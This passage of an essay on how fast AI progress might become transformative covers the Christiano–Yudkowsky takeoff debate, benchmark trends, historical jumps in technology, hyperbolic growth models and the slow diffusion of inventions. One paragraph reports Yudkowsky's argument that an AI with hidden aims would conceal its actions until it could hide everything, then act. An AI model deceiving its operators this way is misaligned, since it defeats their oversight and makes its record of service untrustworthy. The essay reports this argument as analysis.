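| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The total almost doubles in the first four years, and ordinary growth in people's own output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow. Yet AI's whole contribution in year 1 could be mistaken for the effect of a good harvest, and by year 5 the economy is doubling annually. If AI's output quadrupled each year instead, the total would rise by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast. Growth is continuous in both cases. Christiano's test distinguishes steep growth from even steeper growth, so a continuous takeoff can count as either slow or fast.

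*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* models AI progress as a continuous function of computing power and research, and it also suggests that continuous progress could be fast. It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's mental work to being able to do all of it, if that happens by 2100. It gives a probability of about 10% to less than three months, 25% to less than a year and 50% to less than three years. These times are short partly because AI would probably automate AI research before most other jobs, so it would already be speeding up its own development when it reached the 20% mark.

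### Almost critical, one hour earlier

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions come first. An hour before Fermi's team had a critical nuclear pile in Chicago, they had an almost critical one. But he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the currency that came a year before Bitcoin with a tenth of its transactions. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because online shops and currencies attract users partly by having users already, so small differences between early rivals grow into huge ones. The Wright brothers are a better example for him, because they built earlier prototypes but none that flew at a fifth of the speed.

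Much of the 2021 exchange concerned AlphaGo, the program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that beat the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky regarded it as a break in the trend that should have embarrassed people who expected smooth progress. Christiano thought the jump was worth a few years of progress at most, and attributed it to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers held the record. Once an industry has invested trillions of dollars, he argued, others have already taken the easy gains, so nobody can make a similar jump.

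Yudkowsky answered that important inventions often come from poorly funded parts of a well-funded field. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny part of the world's spending on transport. A trillion dollars could go into AI, and the decisive system could still come from a side project that nobody else had thought worth copying. I see no way to rule this out in advance, and Christiano offered only the general pattern as a reason to doubt it.

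Yudkowsky also argued that smoothly growing abilities can produce abrupt behaviour. An AI that wants something its operators don't has good reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of what it does, and to act once a slight improvement makes it sure of hiding everything. This assumes that the AI has hidden aims, which is a separate claim. If it does, its operators could learn little from a smooth record of useful service.

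He also objected to measuring any of this by world output. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but getting permission to sell it takes years. He expected regulation to hold back every system that was merely very useful, until one could bypass governments altogether. His main forecast was that growth would stay at about 5% a year until everyone died within seconds. Slow adoption is usually an argument for gradual change, but here it makes the change more abrupt by stopping weaker systems from transforming anything first. Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots and chips leave plenty of room for growth, and that some countries would surely allow it.

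### Keeping score

Christiano made predictions that people could check before any takeoff. He expected AI to become gradually more useful in many industries, investment to rise quickly, and systems to pass slowly through the human range on many tasks. Yudkowsky's firmest claims were about how it would end. He conceded that he would be only mildly surprised by a world with excellent coding assistants and no takeoff after ten years. Christiano complained that someone who predicts so little beforehand can't later claim that events proved him right.

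Christiano was right about investment. In 2021 he put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' planned capital spending was 77% above the year before. That money buys mostly buildings and chips, so it isn't the same as research spending, but it fits Christiano's view far better than Yudkowsky's.

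Christiano did worse on particular products. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, would start below $10 million a year in revenue and then double annually. At that rate, $10 million in 2022 would have become $80 million in 2025. OpenAI's total annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*), so his guess holds only if coding brought in less than 0.4% of that. He also expected Nvidia to lose its large markup on AI chips. *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, August 2026) shows no obvious sign of this, though revenue doesn't measure markup directly. In both cases he underestimated how much money AI would make, but neither error shows that AI arrived in a jump.

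*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records one clear bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Two companies' systems reached gold in 2025, and a commenter reports that Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability, so it is one bit of evidence in his favour. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, but by less if AI still couldn't solve the hardest problems. Neither system solved the sixth problem, so the smaller increase would apply.

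Even that one bit is weak evidence about whether AI progress is continuous. Christiano had warned that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, because few people had worked on machines that prove theorems. Epoch AI found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had done. The contest had no problems of intermediate difficulty, so a modest improvement and a large one would have earned the same medal.

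Christiano thought a year of 10% growth in world output was very likely before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that such a year would look like the beginning of Christiano's forecast. World growth is still near 3%, so it hasn't settled their disagreement. In the comments on the IMO bet, Christiano suggested a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045.

### One trend, two pictures

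There are better records of AI's abilities than of its economic effects. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*. That is about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 a year Epoch gives for the whole period since September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. That one acceleration changed the rate of progress, whereas a discontinuity worth ten years of progress would have added roughly 150 points at once.

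ARC-AGI-3 gives a very different impression. It is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and on September 3 GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard set-up, as the ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A single steady trend can produce both pictures. Suppose ability rises by 15 points a year, and each point doubles the odds of solving any given task. Here are the scores on two tests, one 15 points harder than the other.

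| Month | Ability gained | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 6 | 7.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 12 | 15 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 18 | 22.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 24 | 30 | 100% | 99.5% |

Someone who followed only one hard test might see no progress for a year and then a sudden jump. An index combines many tests of different difficulty. As scores on one test approach the maximum, scores on a harder one start to rise, so the index keeps rising in a straight line.

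The real ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this account fairly well. Converted into odds, they rose from 1 to 199 in March to about 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. The odds roughly tripled each month until July, then grew slightly more slowly. Three scores are too few to establish a steady rate, and laboratories may have begun to train for such puzzles only after the test appeared, in which case the rise would partly resemble AlphaGo's. The scores also depend on the set-up. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that manages the model's memory in a way OpenAI designed.

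An index that averages many tests can also stay smooth when one important ability jumps. If a model became much better at AI research but improved little elsewhere, the average would barely move, even though that improvement matters most for an intelligence explosion.

For a long time, METR's time horizons were the most natural place to look for a sudden jump in AI progress. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated its horizon at "at least 16 hours". In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) cautioned that its current tasks give no reliable measurements above that length. If the horizon had kept doubling every four months, the rate Anthropic estimates, it would have reached about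 48 hours by October. METR's current tasks would give the same result, "at least 16", for a model that had kept to this trend and one that had jumped to 500 hours.

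## Does history contain jumps and turning points?

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so both sides of the argument look to history for comparisons. Some researchers study individual technologies and ask how often one jumped ahead of its trend. Others study the whole record of population and economic output and ask whether it forms one accelerating curve or several slower ones with breaks between them.

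### Jumps in single technologies

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to syphilis deaths. The researchers started from inventions that people think of as abrupt, such as the cotton gin, then looked for a measure with enough historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. They also paid for suggestions, and Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported rewards of $50 to $500 for a strong example.

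To measure a jump, they extended the earlier trend and counted how many years early the new record came. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the invention came 95 years early.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. Many of these jumps came from records so sparse or noisy that the trend is hard to determine. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, judged only ten events to be clear jumps of over a century. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and the first intercontinental missile. Penicillin isn't among them, because American deaths from syphilis were already falling fast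 before doctors could have used it widely.

Nuclear weapons stand out even among these cases. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives had risen from roughly half that of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, a jump that AI Impacts equates to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace lists several features that might explain it. Fission was a newly discovered source of energy, far denser than any chemical one. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time scientists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth an enormous effort. And a chain reaction needs a critical mass, so halving the material doesn't simply halve the explosion. AI may have a similar threshold, and it certainly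 has the money, but unlike nuclear weapons, it didn't attract interest late.

The size of a jump also depends on the shape researchers assume for the earlier trend. The 7,000-year figure holds if explosives had been improving by a steady percentage. If they had been improving by a fixed amount each century, the same bomb would have arrived about three million years early. There may have been no jump in cost, since AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosions cheaper.

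The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, illustrates the same point on a smaller scale. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was around 400 years ahead of a steady trend in the size of British warships. But those warships had been growing along an accelerating curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ships did not continue to grow along it. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ended up laying telegraph cable, and by many measures shipbuilders took about forty years to exceed it.

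Some jumps in the historical record came from smooth progress. Aeroplanes improved steadily from 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919, when Alcock and Brown did it about four times as fast as the best liner. Sixteen years of improvement appeared in the transatlantic speed record all at once. Anyone following the range and speed of aircraft could have predicted the jump.

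These counts can't give a base rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Its researchers call their result a loose upper bound. They found about one clear jump of over a century per thousand years of each trend. Taken at face value, that gives any single measure of AI a 1% chance of such a jump in a decade, so someone who watches a hundred measures for a decade should expect to see one. Jumps were also much more common in features of products, such as the size of ships (an average of 4.6 per trend), than in other measures (0.7). So a surprising number may be a poor guide to the thing people care about.

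Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, the jump may matter less than the faster progress that follows it.

### The curve that ended in November 2026

Ship sizes were not the only quantity on course for infinity. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted world population to this formula, where N is the number of people and t is the year:

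N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator shrinks to zero late in 2026, so N goes to infinity. Because the exponent is close to 1, population doubles each time about half the remaining years pass. The next doubling takes about fifty years when a hundred remain, and about five when ten remain.

The three engineers had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and these typically differed from the curve by about 7%. They gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The decimal in 2026.87 corresponds to Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, and the exact day was a joke. The paper concludes that our great-great-grandchildren won't starve, but "will be squeezed to death". TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported at the time that von Foerster didn't believe in an infinite population and wanted to make a case for birth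 control.

The table gives the formula's value at the start of each year beside the actual population.

| Year | Years left | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1987 | 39.87 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 2023 | 3.87 | 46.9 billion | 8.1 billion |

For three decades the real population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 Umpleby published a follow-up article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in his *Papers on World Population*). By 2020 the formula gave more than three times the true number.

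Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues chose such a curve because they argued that people can communicate and so work together against nature, which makes life easier for each person as the population grows. Later economists put ideas at the centre of the argument. As David Roodman recounts in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Michael Kremer used this version in 1993 to explain a million years of population growth. Every farmer can use the idea of a plough, even though only one can use a particular plough at a time. More people have more ideas, and better ideas feed more people, so the population grows faster and faster.

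The physicist Victor Yakovenko writes this loop as a pair of equations. If F stands for everything people have achieved, including knowledge and technology, then

dN/dt = aFN and dF/dt = bNF

where a and b are constants. Population grows at a percentage rate set by F, and F grows at a percentage rate set by population. When both are large, each stays roughly proportional to the other, so population grows in proportion to N². That is enough to produce a finite-time singularity.

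The loop broke when better ideas stopped leading to more people. Richer families had fewer children, so technology raised incomes instead of population. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, while the formula required growth of about 14% a year by 2020. The formula would have failed even if families had stayed large, because it required growth of more than 4% a year from about 2002, and hardly any country has ever sustained that without immigration.

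In early October 2026 the predicted day is still five weeks off, but with about eight billion people alive, population is clearly not going to approach infinity by then. The day's passing will refute the idea that a close fit to the past justifies confidence about the future. The engineers noted that they were extending their data by only 4%, which is true if measured in years. But population had doubled only three or four times between the time of Christ and 1958, and their formula implied infinitely many more doublings in the last 4%. Their margin of error covered the fitting of the curve but not the possibility that population would stop following it. The day's passing won't refute the claim in the paper's subtitle, which was that population would approach infinity *if* it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Nor will it show that growth hadn't been accelerating, or that more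 people don't produce more ideas.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that it describes only about three centuries. At first, population grew exponentially, almost tripling about every 2,800 years. From around 3000 BCE growth accelerated, but so gently that population would not have reached infinity until the year 3130. Around 1700 the yearly increase quadrupled, and from then until 2000 the data follow a curve much like the 1960 one, with its singularity in 2030. Since 2000 the data have fallen below this curve.

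On this reading, history had a turning point around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to industry and fossil fuels. The dates match only loosely, since 1693 is just the year where two fitted curves cross, and most of the world hadn't begun to industrialise by then.

His forecast deserves less trust than his account of the past. He replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The fall mirrors the rise because he chose a symmetrical equation, and nothing in it represents births or ages. Such a fall would require an average of 75 million more deaths than births a year. The peak already looks too low, because the population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and at about 1% growth would pass 8.23 billion within two or three years.

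### One curve or several?

Population is a poor measure of human abilities once technology makes people richer instead of more numerous, so later researchers turned to world output. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided two million years of world output into three periods of steady exponential growth. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Farming replaced hunting fairly sharply because the two competed for the same land and labour. The shift to industry was far more gradual because industry made farms more productive and farms released workers for factories.

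Each step made growth roughly 150 to 240 times faster. If another step of that size followed, output would double every one to three weeks, and Hanson thought this might happen within a century. Hanson later gave a doubling time in days. This extrapolates from three ratios, one of which compares growth among human hunters with the growth of animal brains, so the narrow range means little.

The model also puts the midpoint of the change from farming to industry in 2020, so it can now be checked against actual growth. At the midpoint, growth should be about 5.5% a year, the average of the farming and industrial rates, and still rising. World growth is actually near 3%.

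Roodman tried a single accelerating curve instead, with random variation to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. He fitted it to world output since 10,000 BCE and ran it thousands of times. Some simulated histories reached infinite output thousands of years earlier than others. Starting from the real economy of 2019, the median run reached it in 2047, with a margin of 16 years. The estimated chance of never reaching it was 1 in 10^69. No forecast about human affairs can justify that much certainty, and the chance is so small because the equation leaves little room for any other outcome.

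Roodman tested his equation by fitting it only to the data before a given date, then comparing what came next with the simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in over 90% of the runs, and since 1990 it has been persistently low relative to them. A single curve therefore misses both the surge of the nineteenth century and the steadiness of recent decades. *Hyperbolic growth* shows the steadiness more simply by listing how long each doubling of world output took. The doubling that ended in 1765 took 200 years, the one ending in 1900 took 40, and the one ending in 1975 took 15. The next took 20, and the one after that was slower still.

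AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that a single curve implies growth should keep speeding up, while a sequence of modes implies steady growth for now and perhaps a sudden change to much faster growth later.

The data may not be good enough to decide. Before about 1800, the figures for world output are mostly population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income. The figure for 10,000 BCE, for instance, is 4 million people times $400. Hanson and Roodman were largely fitting new equations to the same kind of guesses that von Foerster used, so their agreement that growth accelerated isn't independent confirmation. In a comment under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a modeller who appears to be Roodman calls the data "so bad" that elaborate mathematics may add little to ordinary argument.

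William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, used better data over a much shorter period. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he asked whether cheaper computing was already pushing the economy towards explosive growth. His answer depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs, including labour. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If firms increase their use of computing per worker by more than about 10%, computing takes a growing share of spending and can eventually drive the whole economy. If the increase is smaller, computing's share shrinks and labour limits growth.

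In one simulation, Nordhaus assumed that this response was strong enough, with labour fixed and capital improving by 10% a year. Growth then accelerated even though the pace of invention did not increase. Before a singularity of this kind, productivity should rise faster and faster, and the share of income going to the owners of capital should climb towards 100%. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of the paper, productivity growth was slowing, and Nordhaus concluded that no singularity was likely before 2100. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, counts six predictions in the paper and notes that the best estimates contradict four of them.

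This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary computers were already leading the economy of 2015 to a singularity. It is much weaker evidence about AI that can do research, because Nordhaus tested for a slow build-up across the whole economy, and an explosion that began inside a few laboratories would not show up in national accounts until late.

For the old curve to resume, something would have to produce ideas and grow in number as the economy grew, as population once did. A richer country can build more steam engines, but steam engines don't invent anything. AI systems that do research could meet both conditions, since a company with more money can run more of them. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another explosion.

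Even so, the number of AI researchers would have to grow faster than new ideas became harder to find. Roodman adds that real inventions take time to spread, whereas in his equations every idea reaches the whole world at once. As with Ord's generation times, including this delay removes the infinity, but growth could still be enormous.

### Already behind us, or always just ahead?

Two critics have used history to question whether the singularity belongs only to the near future. One of them, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, argues in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that it was the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He says that period fits the usual description of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially, and nobody could foresee where it would lead. Railways and telegraphs abolished old limits of space and time, and human life changed beyond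 recognition. Markets and bureaucracies were vast, inhuman systems that processed information and treated people as material. Shalizi introduces the idea as a "semi-crank pet notion", but the similarities he lists are hard to dismiss.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly says there is no special moment. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he points out that an exponential curve on an ordinary chart always looks nearly flat until recently and nearly vertical at the end, wherever the chart stops. Extending the chart by ten years makes the part that looked vertical look flat. Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart and concluded that the explosion was due in his own time.

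Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that an exponential curve looks the same at every point but argued that its effects differ. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. When it grew from 10 million to 20 million, the curve had the same shape, but the consequences were far larger. This is a fair answer, but it places the turning point in how people live rather than in the curve.

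Kelly's argument also doesn't work against the 1960 formula. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* notes that a true mathematical singularity needs growth faster than any exponential. The date of such a singularity is the same for every observer. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used their formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Franklin would not have used it to put the singularity in 1800. Falling birth rates removed that singularity, and nobody could have discovered this from an argument about charts.

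Britain industrialised first, so it is a natural place to test both critics. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that British output grew by about 0.7% a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.3% from 1780 to 1801 and 2% from 1801 to 1831. An economy doubles in a century at the first rate and in 35 years at the last. The rate would have stayed the same if growth had been exponential, so these decades were unlike the ones before, and Kelly is wrong to treat every point as equal.

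But by AI Impacts' method there was no jump. By 1831 Britain's output was at a level it would have reached only around 1904 at the old growth rate. That lead of more than seventy years took half a century to build up, and even at the end, a year's growth equaled less than three years' growth at the old rate. Much of the extra output went to a larger population. Output per person rose by only about 0.5% a year between 1801 and 1831, or some 16% in total, which a run of bad harvests could easily hide.

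This supports another of Kelly's claims, that people inside such a change can't see it. He imagines cavemen around a fire. One announces that they are talking, and the others have no idea what he means. Thomas Malthus was in roughly the same position as those others when, in 1798, he published his argument that population would always keep most people poor. The country he was writing in was already starting to escape that poverty.

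Shalizi's dates are harder to defend than his comparison. World output grew faster after 1918 than before, doubling fastest between 1960 and 1975, and population growth peaked in 1968. In 1918 most people still worked on the land. If the industrial revolution was a singularity, it lasted well over a century and reached some countries several generations after others.

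## Why do inventions take decades to change society, and will AI?

The industrial revolution took generations partly because an invention changes little until people reorganise their work around it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the same course. They compare it to electricity and predict profound effects spread over decades. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027, became the best-known case for gradual change.

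The word "normal" has misled some readers into thinking that "AI as Normal Technology" predicts AI will stop improving. A guide to the essay, published in the newsletter of the same name, corrects this. The essay predicts slow effects even if AI keeps improving rapidly, so a new model's benchmark scores, good or bad, are weak evidence about the essay's thesis. Better evidence comes from what people do with AI once they have it.

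### Four stages, each with its own delays

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan splits the path from a laboratory result to a changed society into four stages.

| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | A large language model | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation, or making products | A code editor with AI built in | Products need to be reliable | Trials of how much the product helps |
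| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic statistics |

A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, applies a shorter version of this chain to legal work. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading most law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

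Researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades because other ideas were more fashionable. Turning research into products is difficult because a system that can do a task may not do it reliably. An assistant that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only about two times in three.

People are also cautious about adopting technology where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used statistical methods that were decades old. They also cite a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The last stage often needs many people to act together, which is why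 air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology.

Slow adoption can also hold back invention, because AI often has to learn from use. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but the process took over two decades because each round required driving safely on real roads. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes this reliance on real-world use as a basic difference from AI 2027, in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation.

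Few people reject the chain, and Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "almost tautological". People disagree about how long each stage lasts, and the main evidence on this question is historical.

### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet in 1899, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to the Stanford economic historian Paul David (1990). Both shares took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. David wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", adapting a well-known remark about computers, which in 1990 had also failed to raise productivity noticeably.

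His explanation begins with the layout of a steam-powered factory. One huge engine turned a system of shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to every machine. To keep the shafts short, builders stacked the floors around the engine. The belts all ran at the same speed, and managers had to put machines where the shafts could reach them, even when that didn't suit the order of the work.

The first factory owners to switch to electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a lighter, single-story building with machines arranged in the order of the work. Workers could also stop one machine without stopping the others.

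Owners could have made this change much earlier, but their old factories still worked, and replacing them was rarely profitable. The change therefore happened fastest in growing industries, which needed new factories anyway.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly after the First World War. They linked this to the new kind of factory, which needed less fixed capital and produced more per worker. David estimated statistically that the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in the 1920s. At the same time, immigration had fallen and wages had risen sharply, so employers had more reason to save labour.

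The comparison with AI has limits, and David (1989) himself warned against taking his parallel with computers too literally. A company can adopt AI without rebuilding its premises, so it doesn't have to wait for a building to wear out. Its equivalent of the old shafts might be a chain of approvals designed for people who each take a day to read a document. If AI reads the document in a minute but the chain stays the same, the company is like a factory that replaced its engine but kept the shafts. Whether managers can redesign approvals faster than earlier managers could rebuild factories is an open question.

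### Why productivity can fall first

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) showed that a general-purpose technology can make measured productivity look too low at first and its growth look too high later. This happens because firms spend heavily on things that national accounts mostly don't count, such as training and new ways of working.

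Suppose a firm has 100 workers, who produce 100 units a day. For two years, ten of them stop producing and redesign how the firm works. Output falls to 90 units a day, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though those ten people are creating something valuable. When they return to production, the firm makes 120 units a day. Measured productivity then jumps by a third, from 90 to 120, though the new methods are only a fifth more productive than the old ones. A graph of productivity over these years dips and then climbs, like a J.

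Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017, once they counted this kind of computer-related investment. The J-curve makes weak early numbers for AI hard to interpret, because they could come before a boom or result from wasted investment.

### How long inventions took to arrive

Electrification is a single case, and people chose it as an example partly because it was slow. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies.

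*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and solar power. The lag averaged 41 years but varied greatly.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
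| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The economists estimated these lags by using the shape of each technology's growth in a country to infer when it had arrived there. Only 57% of the estimates were plausible and precise enough to use, and a few of those still put a technology's arrival before its invention. It is still broadly clear that digital technologies arrived much faster than older ones, while solar power and electric cars, which needed new equipment and often new infrastructure, did not.

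The trend suggests a short lag for AI. Fink and colleagues fitted a line to all the technologies, and it implies that something invented in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, would take about eight years to arrive. Their line for inventions since 1990 implies less than two years. But that second line is based on three generations of mobile network, and the data for those include everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they use it.

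When a technology arrives is also a poor guide to how much people use it. Comin and Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, separated how late a technology reaches a country from how intensively people there use it. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies use a technology on average 53% as intensively as rich ones, and the internet about 44% as intensively. Chatbots reached most countries almost as soon as they existed, so the open question for AI is almost entirely how intensively people will use it.

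### What the speed of diffusion does to growth

How quickly an invention spreads can affect whether its effect is noticeable in the growth figures. For example, a tool that cuts costs by a third on tasks worth a fifth of the economy's output would save about 6.7% of output. If people put the freed labour and equipment to equally good use elsewhere, total output would rise by about that much. This one-time gain would arrive only as fast as the tool spread.

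The table compares a ten-year spread from 1% to 99% of possible users with a thirty-year one. Both are assumed to follow an S-curve, with adoption slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. Economists have often fitted such curves since 1957, when Zvi Griliches used them to describe how American farmers took up hybrid corn.

| | Ten years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Average addition to yearly growth | 0.65 points | 0.2 points |
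| Total gain after five years | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Addition in the fastest year | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |

An economy growing at 3% a year would grow at about 3.65% in the first case and 3.2% in the second. Economists would notice the first increase, but ordinary year-to-year variation could hide the second. After five years of the slow spread, somebody could easily conclude that the tool had failed.

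Even a perfect tool that made all the tasks in this example free would save only a fifth of output. Explosive growth would require AI to keep taking over more kinds of task, and firms to adopt each new ability quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that firms would adopt them quickly, even if AI did keep gaining new abilities.

### Adoption in 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% between November 2025 and July 2026, with no change to the question. If the share keeps gaining half a point a month, it will pass 50% in early 2031, or around the end of 2029 if it follows an S-curve. Either would be faster than the spread of electric motors, but a firm counts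 as a yes even if one person used AI to draft an email, while the figures for motors measure horsepower.

ChatGPT spread much faster among individuals. It reached 100 million users in about two months, and in October 2025 Altman said that more than 800 million people used it every week. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effect depends on how many use it, how much and for what. Surveys found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in 2024, but Narayanan points out that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study behind those figures estimated the resulting rise in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that an hour with AI saved about fifteen minutes.

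Narayanan and Kapoor's most striking example is the slow uptake of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer and were then the most capable. Almost a year after their release, under 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day, according to the guide in AI as Normal Technology. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began picking the right model automatically. The slow uptake supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are slow to change their habits, but the later rise supports their critics, because changing a product so that people don't have to change their habits can remove a barrier in a day.

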